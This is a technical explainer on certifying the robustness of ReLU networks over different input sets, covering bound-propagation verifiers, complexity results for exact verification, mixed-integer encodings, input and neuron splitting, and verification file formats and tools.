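The crude baseline verified no images on any of these networks. On CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN verified 12.5% of images, and BICCOS, which adds further linear constraints to branch and bound, verified 13.5%. Both did better than SDP-CROWN alone but took about two minutes per image. Adding branch and bound to SDP-CROWN raised its result on CNN-A-Adv by 9.5 percentage points. To save time, the verifier computes the affine-image term once, before the first split, and keeps its multipliers fixed in all subproblems.

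These are large gains, but they come from the developers' own tests in a preprint. All five networks have the same layout of two convolutional and two dense layers. The tests also impose the affine-image constraint only on the first layer, which is the layer where the constraint is exact and, in these networks, M is sparse. The later layers still use boxes and ellipsoids, so the tests provide little evidence about how well affine images work deeper in a network.

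Part of the gain does not come from the affine-image constraint. On the networks with small spectral norms, the new method verified 2 to 11.5 percentage points more than SDP-CROWN without using that constraint. Most of this difference probably comes from the freely chosen slopes, and some perhaps from the intervals. On the networks without regularisation, Chiu and colleagues compared average margin bounds over 20 images. Free slopes tightened the bounds, the affine image with all tᵢ = 1 tightened them further, and optimising the tᵢ gave the tightest bounds. The tests did not include a full semidefinite solver, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using the row sums.

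The radii are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 32/255 allows a single colour value to change by about 0.125, or all 3,072 values to change by about 0.002 each. The current implementation supports only ReLU networks.

### Other norms

Chiu and colleagues extend the theorem to ℓp balls and axis-parallel ℓp ellipsoids for every p from 1 to ∞. The only change to the offset is that ‖γ(M)‖_q replaces the largest γᵢ, where

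1/max(1, p/2) + 1/q = 1.

This gives q = 1 for p = ∞, so the γᵢ are added up, and q = 2 for p = 4. For p = 1 and p = 2, q = ∞ and the two offset formulas coincide.

The formulas are the same because the relaxation limits only the squares vᵢ². For the ℓ2 ball, the squares sum to at most 1. For the ℓ1 ball, their square roots sum to at most 1, which is not a convex condition. The convex hull of the permitted squares is again the set where the squares sum to at most 1, so the relaxation is the same for both balls. At p = 1, the smaller ball still helps when the verifier computes the intervals and concretizes the final function, but the affine-image term is the same as for the ℓ2 ball.

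For the 784 neurons with zᵢ = xᵢ over the ℓ1 ball of radius 1, the true maximum is 1. Intervals gave 392.5. The extended theorem gives ½ + 14 = 14.5, where ½ comes from exact concretization over the ℓ1 ball and 14 is the constant for the ℓ2 ball. The simplex encoding gives the exact value, as it does for any single hidden layer when only upper bounds on the outputs are needed.

Taking the largest diagonal entry of M as σ would improve the extension for many layers when η = 0. In that case vᵀMv is a convex function of v, so over the ℓ1 ball it is largest at a vertex, where it equals a diagonal entry of M. For the dense layer with random weights and equal multipliers, the change would reduce σ from about 18,300λ to about 900λ. It would not help in the example, where M is already diagonal. Chiu and colleagues report no measurements for norms other than ℓ2.

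## Which input sets make exact verification tractable

For one hidden layer whose outputs all lower the margin, the simplex encoding gives the exact minimum. With d inputs and n hidden neurons, such a margin has the form c − f(x), where

f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ) and every aᵢ ≥ 0.

The network is robust exactly when the maximum of f over the input set is below c. Since f is convex, it reaches its maximum over a polytope at a vertex, so the difficulty of the problem depends largely on the number of vertices.

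### Vertices and cuts

A simplex has d + 1 vertices and an ℓ1 ball has 2d. For a digit image of 784 pixels, a verifier can solve the ℓ1 problem exactly by evaluating the network at the ball's 1,568 vertices. The same check is exact for deeper networks whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative, called input-convex neural networks, because their output is still a convex function of the input.

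A box has 2ᵈ corners, and no general method avoids the exponential cost. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network that shows why. Take a graph with one input per vertex and two neurons per edge, and let

f(x) = Σ [max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)] = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

with both sums over the edges. At a corner of [0, 1]ᵈ, the inputs equal to 0 and those equal to 1 split the vertices into two groups, and f counts the edges between the groups. Its maximum over the box is the size of the largest cut in the graph. Finding that size is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. (The six neurons max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) from the section on neuron hulls form this network for a triangle, whose largest cut is 2.) Over the unit simplex, the same network's maximum is the largest number of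 edges that meet at one vertex, which takes a single pass over the graph to compute.

The ℓ0 ball lies between these cases. If an attacker may set t pixels to any value in [0, 1], the worst attack on a convex f sets each of those pixels to 0 or 1, which leaves C(d, t)·2ᵗ candidates. For 784 pixels, that is 1,568 candidates for t = 1 and about 640 million for t = 3. The number of candidates is polynomial in d for any fixed t, but at t = d the input set is the whole box. An ℓ1 ball restricted to the pixel range also becomes the whole box once its radius is large enough.

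### The zonotope identity

The ℓ2 ball has no finite list of vertices, so comparing it with the others needs a different argument. Set all biases to 0 and all output weights to 1; any positive output weight can move into wᵢ. For every number s, max(0, s) is the largest value of λs with λ between 0 and 1. Choosing a separate λᵢ for each neuron gives

Σ max(0, wᵢ·x) = max over λ in [0, 1]ⁿ of (Σ λᵢwᵢ)·x = max over z in Z of z·x.

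Here Z is the zonotope of all sums Σ λᵢwᵢ, also written Σ [0, wᵢ]. Now maximise over x in the unit ℓp ball. The order of two maxima does not matter, and for fixed z the largest z·x is the dual norm of z. Therefore

max over ‖x‖_p ≤ 1 of Σ max(0, wᵢ·x) = max over z in Z of ‖z‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, 1), the zonotope is a hexagon with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1). The point (2, 2) has the largest norm in all three cases.

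| Input set | Norm to maximise over Z | Maximum | An input that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | ℓ∞ | 2 | (1, 0) |
| ℓ2 ball | ℓ2 | √8 ≈ 2.83 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| ℓ∞ ball | ℓ1 | 4 | (1, 1) |

Biases add one coordinate to the zonotope. The generators become (wᵢ, bᵢ), and the quantity to maximise is ‖z‖_q + β, where β is the last coordinate. The same formulation covers balls around an image x₀, because the substitution x = x₀ + δ only changes the biases.

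Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove the same identity for the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. When the biases are zero and the output weights are non-negative, this constant equals the network's maximum over the unit ball. Results about the Lipschitz constants of convex networks therefore also apply to verification.

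### Sorting the norms

For the ℓ1 ball, the verifier must find the largest absolute value that any coordinate takes over Z. The earlier formula for affine functions over a zonotope gives the largest and smallest value of each coordinate, and computing all 2d values takes about nd operations.

For the ℓ∞ ball, the ℓ1 norm of z is the largest of the 2ᵈ sums ±z₁ ± … ± z_d. Each sum can be maximised over Z in polynomial time, so the total time is 2ᵈ times a polynomial. Jordan and Dimakis note that maximising the ℓ1 norm over a zonotope is equivalent to the Grothendieck problem of choosing signs sᵢ and tⱼ to maximise Σ Mᵢⱼsᵢtⱼ. They solve its linear-programming relaxation in linear time. A semidefinite relaxation is tighter and, by Grothendieck's inequality, gives a bound at most 1.79 times the true maximum.

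A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if an algorithm solves it in time g(d) times a fixed polynomial in the instance size, where g may grow at any rate. The box problem with non-negative output weights meets this definition with g(d) = 2ᵈ. A W[1]-hard problem almost certainly does not. The standard example is finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph with n vertices. Trying all groups of k takes about nᵏ steps, and no known method removes k from the exponent.

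By this measure, the Euclidean ball is harder than the box. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that maximising the ℓp norm over a zonotope is W[1]-hard in d for every fixed rational p strictly between 1 and ∞. The dual exponent q is then also rational and strictly between 1 and ∞, so the result covers every ball with such an exponent, including ℓ2. NP-hardness has been known since work by Bodlaender and colleagues in 1990, but the dependence on d stayed open until August 2026, when several groups settled it independently. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved the ℓ2 case, and an automated AI pipeline that Das and colleagues describe also produced a proof of it.

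The proofs rely on the ball being round. Any number of candidate points on a circle, together with their opposites, form the vertices of a centrally symmetric polygon, which is a zonotope. These vertices are exactly the polygon's furthest points from the centre, so maximising the norm forces a choice among arbitrarily many options while using only two coordinates. Further coordinates carry a label for each option, so that the norm is largest when the choices in different polygons are compatible. In the construction by Das and colleagues, a search for k connected vertices needs only 2k coordinates. This approach fails for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, whose unit circles have straight sides, because points between two candidates on the same side have the same norm as the candidates.

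The known exact algorithms for ℓ2 enumerate the vertices of the zonotope. With 20 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the zonotope can have about 10⁴⁰ vertices, while the 20-dimensional box has about a million. Das and colleagues show that no exact algorithm is much faster than this enumeration if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Under that hypothesis, which most researchers accept, deciding whether a formula with three literals per clause is satisfiable takes exponential time in the number of variables.

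Approximating the norm problem is easier in theory. For any fixed relative error ε, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs d, and Shenmaier gives a randomised algorithm whose running time is (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ times a polynomial. With ε = 0.1 and 20 inputs, the first factor is about 3 × 10²⁶. For ℓ2, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that no deterministic algorithm can run in time polynomial in 1/ε with an exponent independent of d, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable.

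### Output weights of mixed sign

The advantage of the simplex and the ℓ1 ball depends on the network being convex, and it may not be if some output weights are negative. A verifier that could handle every one-hidden-layer network over a simplex could also handle every such network over a box.

Let F be a network with one hidden layer and output weights of any sign, and suppose we want its maximum over [0, 1]ᵈ. Stretch the simplex to the set T of points with tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ tᵢ ≤ d. It contains the box, because the coordinates of a point in the box sum to at most d. Then subtract a penalty for leaving the box:

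G(t) = F(t) − C Σ max(0, tᵢ − 1).

The constant C must be at least as large as the slope of F along any coordinate axis. It is enough to set C to the largest value of Σₖ |aₖwₖᵢ| over all inputs i, where aₖ is the output weight of neuron k and wₖᵢ is its weight on input i. The maximum of G over T then equals the maximum of F over the box.

1. On the box the penalty is zero and G = F, so the maximum of G is at least that of F.
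2. For any t in T, let t′ be the point obtained by lowering every coordinate above 1 to 1. It lies in the box. The total amount of lowering is Σ max(0, tᵢ − 1), so F(t) exceeds F(t′) by at most C times this sum. Hence G(t) ≤ F(t′), and the maximum of G is at most that of F.

G still has one hidden layer, with d more neurons than F, and substituting t = dz turns T into the unit simplex. The problem is therefore also NP-hard over a simplex. An ℓ1 ball of radius d contains the box [−1, 1]ᵈ, so the same argument works for the ball with two penalty neurons per input, max(0, xᵢ − 1) and max(0, −xᵢ − 1).

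In the cut network for a square, a graph with four vertices and four edges, two edges meet at each vertex, so C = 2. At the simplex vertex (4, 0, 0, 0), F is 8 and the penalty is 6, so G = 2. By symmetry, G is also 2 at the other three nonzero vertices of the simplex, and it is 0 at the origin. But the maximum of G over the simplex is 4, at (1, 0, 1, 0), which is not a vertex, so checking only the vertices would certify a false upper bound of 2.

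The neuron hulls remain sound here but are no longer exact. Over the stretched simplex, the hull of max(0, tᵢ − tⱼ) gives the upper bound tᵢ, so the eight cut neurons can sum to as much as 2Σtᵢ in the relaxation. At (1, 1, 1, 1) this bound is 8 with no penalty, twice the true maximum. The hulls over the original box give exactly 4 for this graph, so a verifier gains nothing by using the stretched simplex instead.

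### Few inputs, and zonotope containment

A network with few inputs might still be easy to verify. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, the neurons switch on or off along n hyperplanes, which cut the input space into on the order of n^d regions. The network is affine on each region, so a verifier can solve one linear program per region. With L hidden layers of n neurons, the number of regions grows to at most about n^(Ld). For a fixed depth and number of inputs, this bound is polynomial in n, but the exponent is usually too large for this method to be practical.

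*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that deciding whether a one-hidden-layer network ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d. Under standard complexity assumptions, d therefore has to appear in the exponent of the running time. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, enumerating the regions is essentially the fastest possible method.

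Their proof starts from a graph whose vertices have k colours and asks for k mutually connected vertices, one of each colour. The network has one input per colour. It assigns each vertex a whole number such that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. The building block is a spike made of three neurons,

max(0, 8(x − v) + 1) − 2 max(0, 8(x − v)) + max(0, 8(x − v) − 1),

which equals 1 at x = v and 0 once x is at least 1/8 away from v. Spikes on each input reward the numbers of vertices with the right colour. Wider spikes on each sum of two inputs reward the sums that belong to edges. Suppose the red vertices have the numbers 1 and 2, the blue ones have 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 1 and 8. Then the output reaches its maximum of 3 at the input (1, 8), where all the rewards apply. If the graph lacks the required group of vertices, at least one reward is zero at every input, so the maximum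 is lower by at least 1. Each spike needs the negative weight in the middle, which is why the construction is unavailable to convex networks.

Froese and colleagues then remove the biases, which makes the problem geometric. For an input x, the neurons with positive output weights add the largest value of z·x over points z in a zonotope Z⁺, and those with negative output weights subtract the largest value over a second zonotope Z⁻. If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, the output is never positive. Otherwise, a hyperplane separates some point of Z⁺ from Z⁻, and an input perpendicular to that hyperplane gives a positive output. Proving that the output is never positive is therefore the same as proving that Z⁻ contains Z⁺. Zonotope containment also has to be checked in robotics and control.

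For example, the network max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) compares the unit square with its diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The diagonal lies inside the square, so the output is never positive. Replacing x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂ moves the end of the segment from (1, 1) to (1, −1), which is outside the square, and the input (1, −1) then gives an output of 1.

For a network without biases, whether the output is positive somewhere in a ball around the origin doesn't depend on the norm. Halving the input halves the output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere in every such ball. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ problems are therefore equally hard. Approximating the maximum output within any constant factor is no easier, because the estimate would show whether the maximum is positive.

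More layers make the problem harder. With L hidden layers, it is hard for W[L], a class that probably contains harder problems as L grows. With unlimited depth, it is NP-hard even with one input coordinate, because one real number can encode many choices as digits, which successive layers can extract one by one. Reducing the number of coordinates therefore does not guarantee tractability for arbitrarily deep networks. With one hidden layer, the brightness change discussed earlier is easy to verify because its base set is an interval. The output is piecewise linear in z, so it is enough to check both ends and at most n breakpoints.

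The table summarises the results for one hidden layer. The entries for the ℓ0 ball assume that each changed pixel stays in [0, 1].

| Input set | All output weights non-negative | Output weights of mixed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | d + 1 evaluations | NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d |
| ℓ1 ball | 2d evaluations | NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d |
| ℓ0 ball, t changes | C(d, t)·2ᵗ evaluations | about C(d, t)·nᵗ linear programs |
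| ℓ∞ ball or box | NP-hard, 2ᵈ evaluations | NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d |
| ℓp ball, p rational, 1 < p < ∞ | NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d | NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d |

### Random noise in the weights

Constructions such as the spikes rely on carefully matched weights, which training is unlikely to produce. Small random changes to the weights might therefore make hard networks easy to verify. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming can take exponential time on specially designed problems, but it is fast on average after slight random changes to their coefficients.

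Soltanalian shows that adding random noise to a network's weights and biases is unlikely to make exact verification tractable. In his model, an adversary chooses the network, every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise, and the resulting values are clipped to [−2, 2] and rounded. If an exact verifier ran, for every initial network, in expected time polynomial in the size of the network, the number of bits and the inverse of the noise level, then randomised algorithms could solve all NP problems in polynomial time, which few researchers believe. The result already holds for one hidden layer over the unit box, with at most three inputs per neuron, original weights between −1 and 1 and a noise level of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

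The proof encodes a logical formula with m clauses, using four neurons per clause, so that the network's maximum is one third of the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. It is NP-hard to tell formulas whose clauses can all hold at once from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. The maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between leaves a gap of m/60 ≈ 0.017m on either side. The noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average and changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Both the gap and the noise grow in proportion to m, so the argument also holds for larger networks. An ordinary hardness proof with a constant gap would fail, because the noise in thousands of weights would exceed the gap.

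This noise is very small, and the argument fails at twice this level because the average shift could then exceed the gap. Larger noise might still make the problem easier. The proof also doesn't carry over directly to the stretched simplex, because inputs there can be as large as d and they multiply the noise in the weights.

### What hardness means for trained networks

Unless P = NP, the worst-case result means that no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on every network. A sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time must therefore fail to prove that some robust networks are robust, even among networks with one hidden layer. This includes any verifier that solves a relaxation in polynomial time, regardless of how it describes the input set.

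The results are a poor guide to how hard a particular trained network is to verify. For aircraft collision avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound on the number of linear regions is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Yet Koller and colleagues needed only about 277 subproblems on average across a set of verification problems for these networks. If only s neurons are unstable over the input set, at most 2ˢ on/off patterns remain, whatever the total number of neurons. The radius matters as much as the norm, because fewer neurons are unstable over a smaller ball.

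It is harder to predict which networks will be easy to verify. Froese and colleagues point out that verification can be hard even when weights are small and sparse, since each neuron in their hard one-layer examples has only a constant number of nonzero weights, all of moderate size. Guaranteeing easy verification would require an assumption that keeps the number of regions small, and they know of no natural assumption of this kind that real networks clearly satisfy. They suggest training networks to be easy to verify, or using restricted architectures such as convex networks.

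Suppose a two-class network is restricted so that the score of class B minus the score of class A is a convex function g. For an image of class B, the verifier must show that the minimum of g is positive. This is a convex problem over any norm ball and takes polynomial time. For an image of class A, the verifier must show that the maximum of g is negative, which requires 2d evaluations of g over an ℓ1 ball but is NP-hard over an ℓ∞ ball (a box). The restriction also limits what the network can learn, because the inputs it assigns to class A form a convex set. If A stands for "seven" and the network labels two images "seven", it must give the same label to their pixel-by-pixel average.

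## Exact solvers, splitting and file formats

Exact verification can take exponential time in the worst case, but it is still feasible for many practical problems. One approach is to write the network and the input set as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be integers. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used this approach to check one MNIST classifier on every test image. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proved the rest robust.

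### Norm balls in a mixed-integer program

Let an unstable neuron have preactivation z between l and u. Its output h equals max(0, z) exactly when

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. If the solver lets a take any value from 0 to 1, these constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation. The solver branches on a to recover the exact function.

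The program also needs constraints for the input set. In the table, δ = x − x₀ and n is the number of pixels.

| Input set | Constraints | Extra variables | Type of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε | none | linear |
| ℓ1 ball | vᵢ ≥ δᵢ, vᵢ ≥ −δᵢ, Σvᵢ ≤ ε | n continuous | linear |
| ℓ2 ball | Σδᵢ² ≤ ε² | none | quadratically constrained |
| ℓ0 ball, pixels in [0, 1] | −x₀ᵢaᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ (1 − x₀ᵢ)aᵢ, Σaᵢ ≤ t | n binary | linear |

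For two pixels with x₀ = (0.6, 0.2) and ε = 0.5, the ℓ1 constraints are

v₁ ≥ x₁ − 0.6, v₁ ≥ 0.6 − x₁, v₂ ≥ x₂ − 0.2, v₂ ≥ 0.2 − x₂ and v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0.5.

The solver may choose a vᵢ larger than the actual change, but that only leaves less of the perturbation budget for the other pixels. The encoding takes 1,569 inequalities for 784 pixels. Adding 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 restricts the ball to valid images.

The ℓ2 ball changes the class of solver needed. Tjeng and colleagues require the input set to be a union of polyhedra, which a Euclidean ball is not. The ball's quadratic constraint makes each relaxed subproblem a cone program instead of a linear program. After a branch, linear solvers can usually restart quickly from the parent subproblem's solution, but cone solvers mostly can't.

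For the ℓ0 ball, setting the binary variable aᵢ to 1 allows pixel i to change. Letting the aᵢ take fractional values gives the convex hull of the ball, so the solver has to branch on pixels as well as neurons.

### Neuron bounds

The program is exact for any valid bounds l and u, but loose bounds make it much slower to solve. In one test, Tjeng and colleagues computed the neuron bounds over all valid images and added the perturbation ball constraint only afterwards. The average time per image rose from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds, and the average number of search nodes from about 2 to 650.

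They also point out that interval arithmetic gives the best possible bounds for the first layer, because each input varies independently. The inputs vary independently over a box but not over an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball. In the two-pixel example, let the preactivations be x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Over the enclosing box they range over [−0.2, 1.8] and [−0.6, 1.4], so both neurons need a binary variable. Over the ℓ1 ball, the first neuron is always on, so only the second needs one.

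### Splitting the input set

Cutting a box at a value of one pixel gives two boxes, so the verifier can treat each half like the original. A simplex also splits into two simplices if the cut passes through the midpoint of an edge and every vertex not on that edge. Each half has the same vertices as the original, except that the midpoint replaces one end of the edge.

The hull's upper bound on the neuron max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.25) over the unit simplex was 0.75x₁. At (0.5, 0.5) this bound is 0.375, but the true output is 0.25. Bisecting the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1) makes this point a vertex of both halves. The upper bound becomes 0.75x₁ − 0.25x₂ on the half containing (1, 0) and 0.5x₁ on the half containing (0, 1), and both are exact at (0.5, 0.5).

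The simplex encoding can represent half of an ℓ1 ball, even though that half is not itself an ℓ1 ball. Pixel 1 has one vertex for raising it by ε and another for lowering it by ε. The midpoint of the edge between them maps to x₀, so bisecting this edge separates the inputs with δ₁ ≥ 0 from those with δ₁ ≤ 0, without the overlap caused by cutting at z₁ = ½. In each half, the midpoint and the origin both represent x₀, so the verifier can drop one coordinate.

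Half of a Euclidean ball cannot be encoded exactly as a smaller ball or ellipsoid. Its flat face has the same radius as the full ball, so the smallest ball that encloses it is as large as the original. In 784 dimensions, the smallest enclosing ellipsoid has only about 0.06% less volume than the original ball. A verifier that encloses each half in a new ball or ellipsoid therefore gains almost nothing from the split, so it has to keep the cut as a separate linear constraint.

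Splitting the input works best for networks with few inputs. Cutting every pixel of a digit image just once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

### Splitting on a ReLU

For image classifiers, verifiers usually split on the sign of a preactivation z instead. The description of the input set stays the same, and each branch adds one constraint. This constraint is linear in the input only for first-layer preactivations, but bound propagation gives a linear constraint for later layers. If the branch requires z ≥ 0 and bound propagation gives z ≤ gᵀx + r, every input in the branch must satisfy gᵀx + r ≥ 0.

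On the branch z ≥ 0, β-CROWN subtracts βz from the function it minimises, where β ≥ 0 is the multiplier for the split. This never raises the function on the branch, so the minimum over the whole input set remains a valid lower bound.

β-CROWN could tighten the preactivation intervals in the same way, but doing so for every neuron takes too long, so implementations usually keep the initial intervals. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, developed two cheaper ways to tighten them.

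- **Relaxed clipping** shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all points satisfying the constraint. The verifier then recomputes every interval over the smaller box.
- **Complete clipping** keeps the constraint and finds the best multiplier for each neuron's bound. For a box and one constraint, the bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of β, so sorting its breakpoints gives the exact optimum. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

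Suppose the input set is the square [−1, 1]², the branch requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and the verifier needs a lower bound on x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5. Without the constraint, the bound is −3.5. Relaxed clipping shrinks the square to [0, 1]² and raises the bound to −0.5. Complete clipping maximises

β − 0.5 − |1 − β| − |2 − β|.

The maximum is 0.5, at β = 2, so the neuron is always on in this branch.

Zhou and colleagues state their theorems for boxes, but the multiplier also works for other norm balls. For a ball of radius 1 around the origin, the dual norm of (1 − β, 2 − β) replaces the sum of absolute values. In this example, β = 2 gives 0.5 for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls too.

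Clipping also uses partial proofs. In the first example of bound propagation, the verifier obtained m ≥ 0.5 − x₁ on the square, which proves robustness wherever x₁ < 0.5. It can therefore clip the square to 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1. Both preactivations then range over [−0.5, 2], and a second pass gives m ≥ 0.1, which completes the proof without a split.

On a benchmark of neural network controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million but only cut the running time from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but increased the running time by 80%. The benefit is clearer on hard problems. For a large region of states of a simulated quadrotor, complete clipping finished in 29 hours, while relaxed clipping and α,β-CROWN without clipping both reached the three-day time limit.

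### How many parts a proof needs

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, studied when splitting makes a relaxation exact. They considered the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which takes the convex hull of all the layer's inputs and outputs jointly. Even this relaxation can be arbitrarily loose on some networks, but it becomes exact if the verifier divides the input set into convex polytopes that each remain a convex polytope after every layer.

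In one of their examples, the input set is [−1, 1]² and the first layer computes

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The network's output is |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which takes four more ReLUs to compute. Its true minimum is 1. The reachable pairs (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with two line segments attached. Their convex hull contains the unreachable point (1, 1), so minimizing over the hull gives 0 instead. Three polytopes are enough to remove this error: the inputs with u₁ = 0, those with u₂ = 0, and those where neither preactivation is negative. Enumerating the on/off patterns would take six cases.

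Mao and colleagues prove that a multi-neuron relaxation never needs more parts than there are on/off patterns over the input set. They also state that single-neuron relaxations need at least that many. This lower bound can only hold in the worst case, because max(0, x) on [−1, 1] has two patterns, but its triangle relaxation gives the exact range [0, 1] without a split.

The results assume that the input set is a polytope. They cover boxes, simplices and ℓ1 balls, but not Euclidean balls.

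### Cutting planes and the ℓ2 ball

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that tightens the relaxation without excluding any real behaviour of the network. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which takes these cuts from a mixed-integer solver. The solver only generates cuts, with its own branching switched off, while bound propagation on a graphics processor does the branching. A cut can combine neurons from any layers with the binary variables a, and each cut adds one multiplier to the backward pass.

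GCP-CROWN was developed for ℓ∞ balls, and the evidence on ℓ2 balls is inconsistent. In 2025, Chiu and colleagues ran it on ℓ2 balls by adding the quadratic constraint to the mixed-integer program. Its share of verified images was five percentage points higher than β-CROWN's on the small MNIST network and at most one point higher on six CIFAR-10 networks. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues left GCP-CROWN out of their tests because its procedure "cannot generate proper cuts" for ℓ2 changes, and they gave no further reason.

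GCP-CROWN can be used for ℓ2 balls but seldom helps. Cuts derived from the enclosing box are sound but can be too weak. For h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), the box of radius 1 gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which the individual intervals already imply. The useful cut for the ball is h₁ + h₂ ≤ √2. Many standard cuts combine linear constraints, which may explain why a solver rarely finds cuts that depend on the ball's quadratic constraint.

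### File formats and tools

VNN-LIB is the text format used by the yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP. A file declares one variable for each network input and output and lists constraints on them. The constraints describe a counterexample, so "unsat" means the property holds. Most competition files give each input a lower and an upper bound. The syntax also allows linear constraints that link several inputs, but many tools reject them.

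The tools differ mainly in what they accept through their own interfaces. The following are long-standing features, and newer releases may accept more.

- **α,β-CROWN** expects boxes in VNN-LIB files. Its underlying library, auto_LiRPA, also accepts ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls directly.
- **Marabou** accepts bounds on each variable and linear constraints between variables, which is enough for an ℓ1 ball.
- **NNV** works with star sets, so it can represent any bounded polytope.

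If a tool doesn't accept the input set, the user can often change the network instead. An extra linear first layer turns a box or simplex into its affine image. It also supplies the auxiliary variables that an ℓ1 ball needs, since a VNN-LIB file normally refers only to the network's inputs and outputs.

Property reduction rewrites a complicated property as several simpler ones. DNNV, a framework that passes one specification to many verifiers, automates this. It negates the property, separates the result into alternative cases, and converts each case into a form the chosen verifier accepts. For a digit classifier, a counterexample is an input where any of nine margins is zero or negative, which gives nine cases. The property holds only if the verifier rules out all of them.

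If a case requires several conditions rᵢ ≤ 0 at once, an added ReLU layer can compute Σ max(0, rᵢ). This sum is zero exactly when all the conditions hold, so the verifier can rule out the case by proving that the sum is always positive.

### Supplying an ℓ1 ball

Suppose a verifier accepts only boxes and linear constraints. The input set is again the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.5 around (0.6, 0.2). The margin is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ have preactivations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its true minimum over the ball is 0.3.

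1. Add a first layer that computes x₁ = 0.6 + 0.5(z₁ − z₂) and x₂ = 0.2 + 0.5(z₃ − z₄).
2. Give each of the four new inputs the bounds 0 and 1.
3. Add the constraint z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ ≤ 1.
4. Describe a counterexample by requiring the margin to be at most 0.

The result depends on how the verifier uses the constraint in step 3. If it ignores the constraint, bound propagation gives a lower bound of 0, which proves nothing. Relaxed clipping doesn't help, because any single coordinate can still reach 1. With complete clipping, the best multiplier gives the same intervals as the simplex formula, and the bound rises to 0.3.

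A verifier that accepts only boxes can still use the budget if it becomes part of the output. Let s be the sum of the four inputs, and ask the verifier to prove that

margin + 0.8(s − 1) > 0

over the whole box. Wherever s ≤ 1, the added term is zero or negative, so the margin itself must be positive. Since s is never negative, one extra neuron per layer can carry it to the output without any approximation. In this example, bound propagation gives 0.1, which is enough for a proof. The bound is below 0.3 because the neuron intervals still come from the box.

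The encoding is sound if the new input set covers the whole ball. Because the image of the simplex is convex, checking that each vertex of the ball comes from a permitted z is enough. Here, the four unit vectors give the ball's four vertices, (1.1, 0.2), (0.1, 0.2), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.6, −0.3). A digit image needs 1,568 such checks. Rounding errors can leave a vertex slightly outside the new input set, so ε should be a little larger than the radius to be certified.

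The set must also not be empty. If its constraints contradict each other, a verifier returns "unsat" for every property, which looks like a proof. A simple test is to run the verifier on a property known to be false. The margin at x₀ is 1.3, so the verifier must return a counterexample to the property that the margin always exceeds 1.3.

The final check is to convert every reported counterexample back to pixels, run the original network on it and measure its distance from x₀. For instance, if the tool returns z = (1, 0, 1, 0), the image is (1.1, 0.7), at an ℓ1 distance of 1. This means the tool searched the whole ℓ∞ ball without enforcing the budget.
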